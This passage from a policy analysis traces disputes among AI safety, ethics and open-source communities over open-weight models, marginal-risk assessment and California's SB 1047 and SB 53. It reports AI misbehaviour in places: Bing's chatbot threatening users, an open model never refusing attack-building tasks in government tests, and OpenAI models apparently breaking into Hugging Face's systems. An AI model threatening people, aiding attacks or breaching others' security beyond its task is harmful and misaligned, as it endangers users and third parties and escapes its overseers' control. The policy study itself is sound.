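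Nonprofit developers have trouble finding other backers. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that foundations ask, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" (*How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, 2025). OpenAI also began as a nonprofit.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Concern about hidden interests also came up in a debate over how much proof governments need before they regulate. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 other academics published a call for science- and evidence-based AI policy. They wrote that "highly committal" measures should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address. They asked researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do, and to plan how governments should respond in different circumstances.

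*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that five of the 17 had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded technology companies. The group later added a note that several members had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations. Venkatasubramanian, who had complained of hidden interests in Washington, was one of the 17 but not one of the five.

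Readers should have been told about those ties. Still, the other 12 signed the same text, and Casper and colleagues did not show that the five had changed it to suit their companies. Casper and colleagues also compared calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. But the evidence that smoking caused cancer was already strong by the mid-1960s, whereas much of the evidence about catastrophic AI risk in 2024 was indirect, so asking for more can be reasonable.

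Casper and colleagues have a better argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives. If a government demands proof before it makes companies disclose anything, it may never get the proof. Companies hold much of the evidence about their models and can choose what to publish. In February 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have not happened yet.

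They therefore distinguish limits on what companies may do from rules that make companies document and report what they do. A government needs much less evidence to justify the reporting rules, because they produce the evidence for any later limits. Bommasani's group would probably accept much of this, since it also called for incident reporting and applied its high standard only to highly committal measures. The two sides differ more over rules that could stop or delay a model. Waiting for proof could allow an irreversible disaster, but acting without it could burden developers for no benefit, and no general rule about evidence determines which mistake is worse.

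*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources cited in 2,664 public comments about AI that people and organisations sent to American federal agencies. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but for comments of the same length, they cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. One might expect businesses to cite far more evidence than this if companies do control it.

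Commenters of all kinds often cited their own work, but 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of these citations. They included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" because they drew on many kinds of source. That description is generous, since an advocate can cite laws, studies and news reports that all support one conclusion, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources.

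The study gives some reason to doubt that companies capture agencies by overwhelming them with citations. It cannot show whose comments the agencies followed, because many of the proposals had not yet led to rules. Companies may also put more of their effort into lobbying and private meetings, which a count of citations would miss.

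## Who should decide whether powerful models can be released openly?

A company that has published a model's weights may be unable to obey a law about that model, because it no longer controls it. The provider of a closed model can watch how people use it, block a user, correct a fault or take the model offline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people can run an open-weight model on their own computers, on rented servers or through a hosting service, and that the developer does not normally see what they do with it in any of these cases. Hosting services could do some monitoring, because they know which models they run, but nobody can monitor or recall the copies on private computers.

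Rules that require a company to report misuse, suspend a customer or withdraw a dangerous model are much easier to apply to OpenAI's hosted service than to a model that strangers have downloaded to their own computers. This is partly why California's bill SB 1047 alarmed open-source developers in 2024. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements.

Release also affects which of the communities' "treatments", in Abbott's term, are still possible. Safety researchers often prescribe monitoring and withdrawal, which only work while a company controls the model. Ethics researchers prescribe audits and liability, which still work when a hospital or an employer uses an open model, but not when an anonymous criminal does. Open-source developers want outsiders to inspect and improve models, which they can only do properly with the weights. Once a model is published,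 no later decision can apply to every copy, so each community has good reason to want a say in whether to publish it.

### The arguments of 2023

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that developers should not release some future models openly, "at least not initially". They accepted that open release had done much more good than harm so far, and that existing models probably could not cause the most extreme harms. They worried about models that might soon help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

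Seger and colleagues based their argument on a contrast with ordinary software, where openness usually helps defenders more than attackers because users can install a fix once outsiders have found a flaw. They gave several reasons to expect the reverse with very capable models. People who have the weights can disable a model's safeguards, give it new dangerous abilities, and discover weaknesses they would not have found from outside. Flaws in a model take a long time to study and often have no simple fix. Even if the developer finds a fix, it cannot make anyone install it, and a criminal who benefits from the flaw will keep the old version.

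One set of proposals would provide the benefits of openness in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages, giving researchers and auditors special access, and letting the public take part in decisions about AI. Developers would assess the risks before any open release, including how others might modify the model. Governments would enforce this through liability, licences or fines where the stakes were high enough. Special access still requires somebody to choose who qualifies, as OpenAI does with its approved cyber defenders.

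On 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement in favour of openness. More than 70 people signed it at first, including LeCun and Ng. They acknowledged that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny made technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that governments rushing to regulate could concentrate power in a few companies. They thought openness would help independent researchers, regulators and new companies.

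The Mozilla statement was a short appeal, and its signatories did not say whether any model could be too dangerous to publish. They relied on the history of software, a comparison that Seger and colleagues doubted. But Seger and colleagues were predicting how future models would behave, and nobody could check that prediction in 2023.

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, took a third position in their August 2023 paper "Open (For Business)". They argued that openness does not by itself take power away from large technology companies. A developer who downloads a free model still needs computing power, which a few companies own, and much of the software for building models comes from Meta or Google. Outsiders who build on a company's free tools also improve them at no cost to the company. Widder, West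 and Whittaker added that companies use the language of openness to argue for lighter regulation.

Kapoor and colleagues, who are more favourable to open models, agree that such models are unlikely to make the markets for chips and computing less concentrated. Cheap Chinese models have since given companies that sell model access real competition, but running them still requires chips.

### Marginal risk

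Kapoor and colleagues tried to replace general arguments about openness with a separate assessment of each kind of misuse. The group of 25 included Biderman of EleutherAI, Alondra Nelson, and staff from Meta and Hugging Face. They wanted to estimate marginal risk, which is how much an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, older tools or a web search. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia, for example, adds very little. The table applies their six-step framework to people using AI to search software for security flaws.

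| Step | Question | Answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individual hackers, small groups or states would look for flaws they could exploit |
| Existing risk | How serious is the problem without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, and they need only one flaw while defenders must deal with them all |
| Existing defences | What already protects people? | Several layers of security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for people who report flaws |
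| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminals who had succeeded with one, and providers of closed models cannot easily distinguish attackers from defenders either |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Probably, because they can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models do not greatly favour attackers |

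They concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case but high for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image editors had long made such pictures possible, but open models let people without any skill produce them on an ordinary laptop or phone, and nobody could withdraw the models. In 2024, the clearest evidence against open release came from a present harm of the kind that ethics researchers study, rather than from a catastrophe.

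When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, they found six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also left out AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative, so the framework does not address the safety community's best-known fear.

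The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose ten successive models each increase the number of people able to carry out some attack by 10 per cent. A reviewer who compared each model only with the previous one might approve all ten, although together they would multiply that number by about 2.6. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, so a reviewer could avoid this problem by comparing every release with conditions in the same year.

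In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, also looked at marginal risk in a report that President Biden had ordered. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government not to restrict open models for now, but to monitor the risks and build the expertise to act later if necessary.

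### What newer tests have found

Government testers now measure some of what the Commerce Department wanted to monitor. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Both tested GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to investigate the OpenAI break-in. The research group Epoch AI collects its own measurements in *Open-weight models*. The table shows how much later the best open models came out than closed models of similar ability.

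| Tester and date | Ability tested | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on the answers to a public test, even by accident. Similarly, Z.ai placed the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a test that CAISI had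 kept private. The shortest estimates therefore probably understate the lag, and these figures do not show clearly whether it is shrinking.

A lag of a few months between closed and open models gives people who defend computer systems some time to prepare, provided they can use the closed models in the meantime. AISI warned that it could not tell whether open models would soon match the large advance in hacking ability made by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. In CAISI's test of building working attacks from known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and the open model GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent.

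These tests are also relevant to the judgement that open models add little to the risk from software flaws. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building an attack. AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of open models. Low cost adds to the risk because more people can afford an attack. A long attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

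A result Epoch AI published in October 2026 is more worrying. Firefox's programmers publish security fixes before users receive the update. Epoch AI gave such fixes to a newer open model, GLM-5.3, which identified the flaws they repaired and built working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix in ordinary open-source software is supposed to help defenders, but in this case it briefly helped the attacker.

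By late 2026, open models had an ability that Kapoor and colleagues had not seen criminals use successfully in 2024. That made it look less safe to assume that better models would not greatly favour attackers. The tests do not show that criminals have made much use of this ability. AISI's simulated networks had nobody defending them, and its results cover only cyberattacks, so they provide little evidence about biological weapons.

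Delangue of Hugging Face argues that defenders gain more from open models, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French safety organisation, disagrees in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He thinks attackers adapt faster, since a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run GLM-5.2 within hours of an attack, which few hospitals could do.

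### The dispute over Chinese models in 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Officials in Washington began talking about restrictions. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), they had considered several in 2025. One was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which bars American companies from dealing with listed firms without a licence. Another was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who did not want to stifle innovation had blocked all the plans, but some of those officials had since left.

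An unnamed source told Axios that the leading AI laboratories or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. Sacks, now an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the two leading closed laboratories wanted the government to get rid of their open-source competitors. Officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. Uren (2026) noted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that even OpenAI's head of strategic futures did not think distillation could explain how good Moonshot's Kimi K3 was.

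On 22 July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter asking the government to support open models (Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort (Fortune, 2026), and the first signatories also included Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and Mozilla.

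The signatories argued that open models strengthen competition and let customers keep control of their own data. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control a model once they have released it. But they thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They wanted the government to give researchers and start-ups access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation as a common technique, but accepted that companies could take legal action against unlawful copying. The letter does not mention China, although talk of restricting Chinese models had prompted it.

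Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, recorded that Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend and that it had 235 signatories by 2 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's position can often be predicted from how it makes money. That works for Nvidia, but it does not explain why Google and OpenAI signed, since both mostly sell access to closed models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks they reconsidered because news coverage had come to focus on their absence. Signing was also easy, because the letter did not oblige anyone to release a model.

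Anthropic did not sign. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models because it would not address either of his main fears. An authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its army, whether or not American companies used Chinese models. Terrorists and criminals could still download an open model even if no legitimate business was allowed to.

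Amodei wanted America to take three other measures: keep advanced chips and the machines that make them away from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but not with their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thought biology might favour attackers, because defending a population against a new virus takes years.

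Critics suspected that Anthropic was protecting its business. The Next Web quoted Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese company that makes open models, as saying that who had not signed was "far more interesting" than who had. Masnick pointed out that Anthropic had built its own models from other people's writing, including pirated books, so it was in a poor position to object when others learned from its models' answers. He also thought that restrictions would lead developers around the world to build on Chinese models. Lambert and Xu (2026) had made the same prediction a month earlier in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* and suggested that America invest in its own open models.

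Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese models that would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, which counts against the simplest version of the suspicion about his commercial motives. The suspicion is more plausible on distillation, as it was with Anthropic's framework in June. But a commercial motive does not make Amodei wrong about biology, and the signatories offered no evidence on that point either.

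The effect on open models also depends on what Amodei's tests would require. A dangerous ability might be acceptable only in a closed model, because its provider can watch for misuse and nobody can watch an open one. If the tests required safeguards that users could not disable, all capable open models might fail, and the tests would in effect ban them. Amodei wrote that the tests should show whether open models are riskier, but no test can determine how much risk is acceptable. He also recognised that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to agree.

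By October 2026, the American government had not put any Chinese maker of open models on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau announced tighter rules on renting advanced American chips through data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026). That was much closer to the first of Amodei's measures than to a ban on models.

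### Proposals for a safe harbour

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed an antitrust safe harbour for American laboratories that release open models. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the leading laboratories want an exemption so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. To use the exemption, a laboratory would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. American companies now release open models when it suits them, so developers cannot plan around the next one and often choose a Chinese model instead.

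In Abbott's terms this would be a division of labour, in which evaluators decide whether a model is safe to publish and open-source developers get a steady supply of the models that pass. The laboratories would have an incentive to release some models, which voluntary appeals to openness do not give them. But the exemption would also let the largest companies cooperate more closely, and the models they released might be much less capable than the ones they sold. Widder, West and Whittaker's warning would then apply, because the public would have more open models while the same few companies set the terms.

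In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a different safe harbour, one that would protect researchers rather than companies. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who tested their closed models in good faith. Outsiders could then find more of a model's faults without anyone publishing its weights. But they still could not study its internal workings or keep using it after the company withdrew it, two of the main things researchers want open models for.

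Neither kind of safe harbour would bind Moonshot or Z.ai. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market depend on passing tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. That would influence companies that want American customers, but anyone who had already downloaded a model that failed could keep it. Uren reported that Beijing was also considering export restrictions on open models, as it was unlikely to tolerate its companies giving away tools for serious hacking for long. Since Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, such restrictions could reduce the supply more than anything Washington has proposed.

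## How did the dispute shape California's AI safety laws?

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. All three communities fought over the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly one year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which kept some of what each community had asked for.

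### What SB 1047 would have required

The sponsors of SB 1047 were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis that legislators received in April, reproduced both the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, which shows how far the safety community's public campaign had reached. When the trade group Chamber of Progress wrote that the threats had "no basis in reality", the committee's staff answered with the opinions of Hinton and Bengio. The analysis also quoted the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which deals with discrimination and privacy, but the bill's safety duties concerned only catastrophes.

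As passed by both houses in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model doing what would be a serious crime if a person did it; or something comparably grave. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which is close to the idea of marginal risk.

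Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations.

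The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the thresholds. It reserved five seats, one each for the open-source community, the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and infrastructure security. Legislative leaders would have filled the other four, two of them with academics who knew about AI. In Abbott's terms, this was a settlement written into law, but it did not guarantee the ethics community a seat.

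### Who opposed it

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic had asked for changes, including removing a new state division for frontier models, and Wiener accepted several of them in August.

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because weapons of mass destruction were a matter of national security, while states could deal with bias in hiring, deepfakes and the building of data centres. This would have given the states much of the ethics community's agenda and the federal government the safety community's. But Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so only the states' part could start at once. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon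 Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

Two well-known computer scientists, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, also opposed the bill. Li, of Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* that it would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers, and do nothing about bias or deepfakes. Ng thought legislators should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, much as they regulate machines that contain electric motors rather than the motors.

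Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, combined the ethics and open-source arguments. In her letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. She also feared that companies would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people did with them. Lofgren asked legislators to put the bill aside for further study and did not ask Wiener to add the neglected harms, so her letter used the distraction argument to oppose a safety law rather than to get those harms regulated.

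The ethics community had no common position on SB 1047. Labour organisations supported the bill, and one of its sponsors worked mainly on economic inequality. An essay in Tech Policy Press that September pointed out that a model could satisfy either SB 1047 or the AI Bill of Rights without satisfying the other, since a model that met the bill's requirements could still discriminate and one that didn't discriminate could still cause a critical harm. This is a reason to want two laws, and it may explain why ethics groups had less at stake in SB 1047 than open-source developers did.

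### Would it have ended open-source AI?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill favoured closed models over open ones and that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to it. Others said it would end open-source AI. Whether these claims were right depends on which version of the bill the critics were reading. The table compares the amended April text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* with the bill that passed.

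| Clause | April 2024 | August 2024 | Consequence for open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to stop every copy and derivative on any "person's" computers | The developer must be able to stop the models and derivatives it controls | Downloaded copies no longer count |
| Modified models | All modified copies count as derivatives of the original | Anyone who spends over $10 million and at least 3×10^25 operations on further training becomes the developer of a new model | The original developer is not responsible for heavily altered versions |
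| Incident reports | Any incident affecting a covered model | Incidents affecting the model or derivatives the developer controls | The developer need not track every altered copy |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk that someone could use the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative will cause or materially enable one | A developer could not publish a sufficiently dangerous model |

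In April the objection was valid for the largest models, because a developer that had published a covered model's weights could not have shut down every copy. The only exemption was for models that the developer could show had no hazardous capability. Legislators had fixed this problem by August. The final text also did not count a start-up that cheaply adapted a covered model as a "developer", so Andreessen Horowitz's warning did not apply to the bill that reached the governor.

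The final text seems to contain a mistake on this point. It counted a copy with a small amount of further training as a derivative only if that training cost more than $10 million, though legislators presumably meant less than that. Read literally, the text usually treated a copy that somebody had altered for $1,000 as neither a derivative nor a new model.

The ban on dangerous releases survived. A developer had to consider how others might modify its model, including by removing safeguards, so safeguards on an open model would have done little to help the developer comply. But the ban would have affected very few developers. Wiener said in the spring of 2024 that training the largest models so far had taken about 10^25 operations. Meta's biggest open model that summer, Llama 3.1, had used less than half the computation at which the ban applied. Andreessen Horowitz cited research showing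 that training computation was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an open model could have crossed the threshold within about a year.

SB 1047 would not have ended open-source AI, but it could have kept some of the most capable future models closed, as safety researchers such as Seger had recommended. It might also have deterred companies from releasing safe models, because no court had ruled on what risk from a model was "unreasonable". Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can check what effect it would have had, though Meta became more cautious about open release in 2025 without any such law.

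### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it was not based on evidence about where AI was heading.

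Opponents had said much of this before. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had argued in the spring that small models could present greater risks than large ones. Lofgren had complained about the lack of evidence, and she and Newsom both said they wanted to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The identical wording suggests that someone in the governor's office had read her letter, or that both drew on the same briefing, but it does not show that she changed his mind.

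Newsom rejected other arguments. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", an argument Chamber of Progress had made. He also thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, contrary to OpenAI's main argument. He never mentioned open-source AI, although it had dominated the campaign against the bill.

Wiener's office complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. If the bill was wrong to ignore small models, the natural remedy would indeed have been a broader law. In the month before he vetoed this bill on catastrophic risk, Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. In California in 2024, at least, concern about catastrophe did not keep legislators from dealing with present harms.

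### The working group and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he would work with Li and other experts on a better approach. Li led the resulting group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Safety advocates had reason to be suspicious, because Li had campaigned against the bill and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

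The group's report of June 2025 nevertheless took the safety community's fears seriously. It found "growing evidence" for the risks of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The report recommended publishing safety practices and test results, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. One of its lead writers was Rishi Bommasani, who had organised the earlier call for evidence-based policy. But critics of that call, such as Casper and colleagues, could support disclosure rules too.

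Wiener built SB 53 on the report. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with the bill Newsom had vetoed.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept, often in weaker form** | | |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety protocol | Developers write, publish and follow one | The same, for large developers |
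| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects all employees, and contractors who work on critical risks | Protects employees whose job is to manage critical risks |
| Public computing cluster | A plan for one, called CalCompute | The same |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training computation, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
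| **Dropped** | | |
| Power over models | Shutdown ability and a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | None |
| Outside checks | Annual audits and a Board of Frontier Models | Developers describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | None |
| **Added** | | |
| Reports on models | None of this kind | A transparency report with each new frontier model, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use |
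| Other governments | Gives way to federal law | Also lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal incident rules, and overrides new local rules on catastrophic risk |

SB 53 uses the same computing threshold that Newsom had criticised a year earlier, and it takes no more account of whether a model is making decisions about loans or medical treatment. Its revenue threshold excludes still more developers. Two of his main objections to the bill he vetoed therefore also apply to the law he signed. The new law differed in how much it required of companies, and it had the support of experts he had chosen.

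SB 53's focus on transparency also helps explain why former opponents accepted it. The law does not stop anyone from releasing a model, which removed the open-source community's main complaint. Large companies already published safety frameworks, and even the bill's supporters called its requirements "minimal" compared with existing voluntary practice. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed the route to harmonisation with federal rules and Meta called the law a positive step, though neither statement proves why the company stopped objecting. Several trade associations, whose members include many technology companies, opposed SB 53 to the end.

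The coalition supporting SB 53 was wider than the group that sponsored SB 1047. It included safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, as well as TechEquity Action, Oakland Privacy and the state's labour federation. All of them could use the published reports as boundary objects, shared documents that each group uses for its own purposes, though under SB 53 the companies write the reports.

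The law names ethicists as one of several groups that could fill three seats on the 14-member body planning CalCompute. The open-source community lost its seat on the abandoned board, but the state must consult it, among other groups, when reviewing the law's definitions. Neither these two groups nor safety researchers have any say over the release of a particular model.

### What has happened since

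According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report it. The reason seems to be how the law defines the incidents it covers. Most involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The law also covers a model deceiving its developer, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

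SB 1047 might have worked better. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the definition applied, but it would have had three days to decide whether to report the incident.

On 21 August, ten days before the legislative session ended, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It wanted to define serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger security throughout a model's development. No other major laboratory had asked for changes to the law. The changes would have covered an incident like OpenAI's own, but would not have restored the audits or the ban on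 dangerous releases.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) advised California on implementing SB 53. They say the state must still decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want a stronger system of outside evaluation, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. California's results are hard to judge so far because the state's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

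The careers of the people involved again raise the question of capture. Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's working group, has moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI, and two of the report's writers have joined Coefficient Giving, the safety community's largest funder. Another writer now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The Carnegie report discloses all these moves and says the work was done before most of them, so they are weak evidence of bias in the text. They do suggest that few people know this subject well enough to advise a state, and that companies and donors quickly hire those who do.

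Open-source developers won a clearer victory over a law unrelated to catastrophic risk. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 required operating system providers to ask for users' ages at account setup and pass an age range to apps. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that this suits Apple or Microsoft, but that volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, some of which have no central accounts. After developers complained, legislators revised the rules in a further bill, AB 1856, to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, share and modify it. Slater concludes that legal duties should match what a developer knows and controls. Legislators had accepted the same principle when they limited SB 1047's shutdown clause to models under the developer's control.

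### How much did the rivalry matter?

The open-source community has the strongest claim to have changed the wording of these laws, because specific clauses were amended in line with its complaints. But companies and investors wanted the same amendments, and their influence is hard to separate from that of volunteers. Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill* attributes the August changes to pushback from the technology industry as a whole.

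The safety community's concerns determined which risks the bills covered. SB 1047 defined danger as weapons, cyberattacks and models acting outside human control, and SB 53 kept that definition even though a critic of SB 1047 had helped lead the group behind SB 53. The ethics community's arguments were prominent in 2024, but mostly in letters from people who wanted no bill, and SB 53's rules on models don't address that community's concerns.

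The rivalry does not explain the vety very well. Legislators had already amended the bill to address the strongest open-source objection before it reached Newsom. Lobbying by some of the state's richest companies is at least as plausible a cause, and so are his national ambitions. Many expected him to run for president, which gave him reasons to avoid both a fight with the technology industry and a reputation for ignoring AI. SB 53 helped him avoid both, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that he presented it as a blueprint for other states. The obvious way to weigh these explanations is to compare the amendments with lobbying records and the governor's meetings, but no published study has done so.

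Incidents cannot explain the 2025 law, because the most serious ones came a year later. They much better explain why OpenAI changed its position in August 2026, when its own models had just done the kind of thing safety researchers had warned legislators about.

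## Whose account of risk did European and British institutions adopt?

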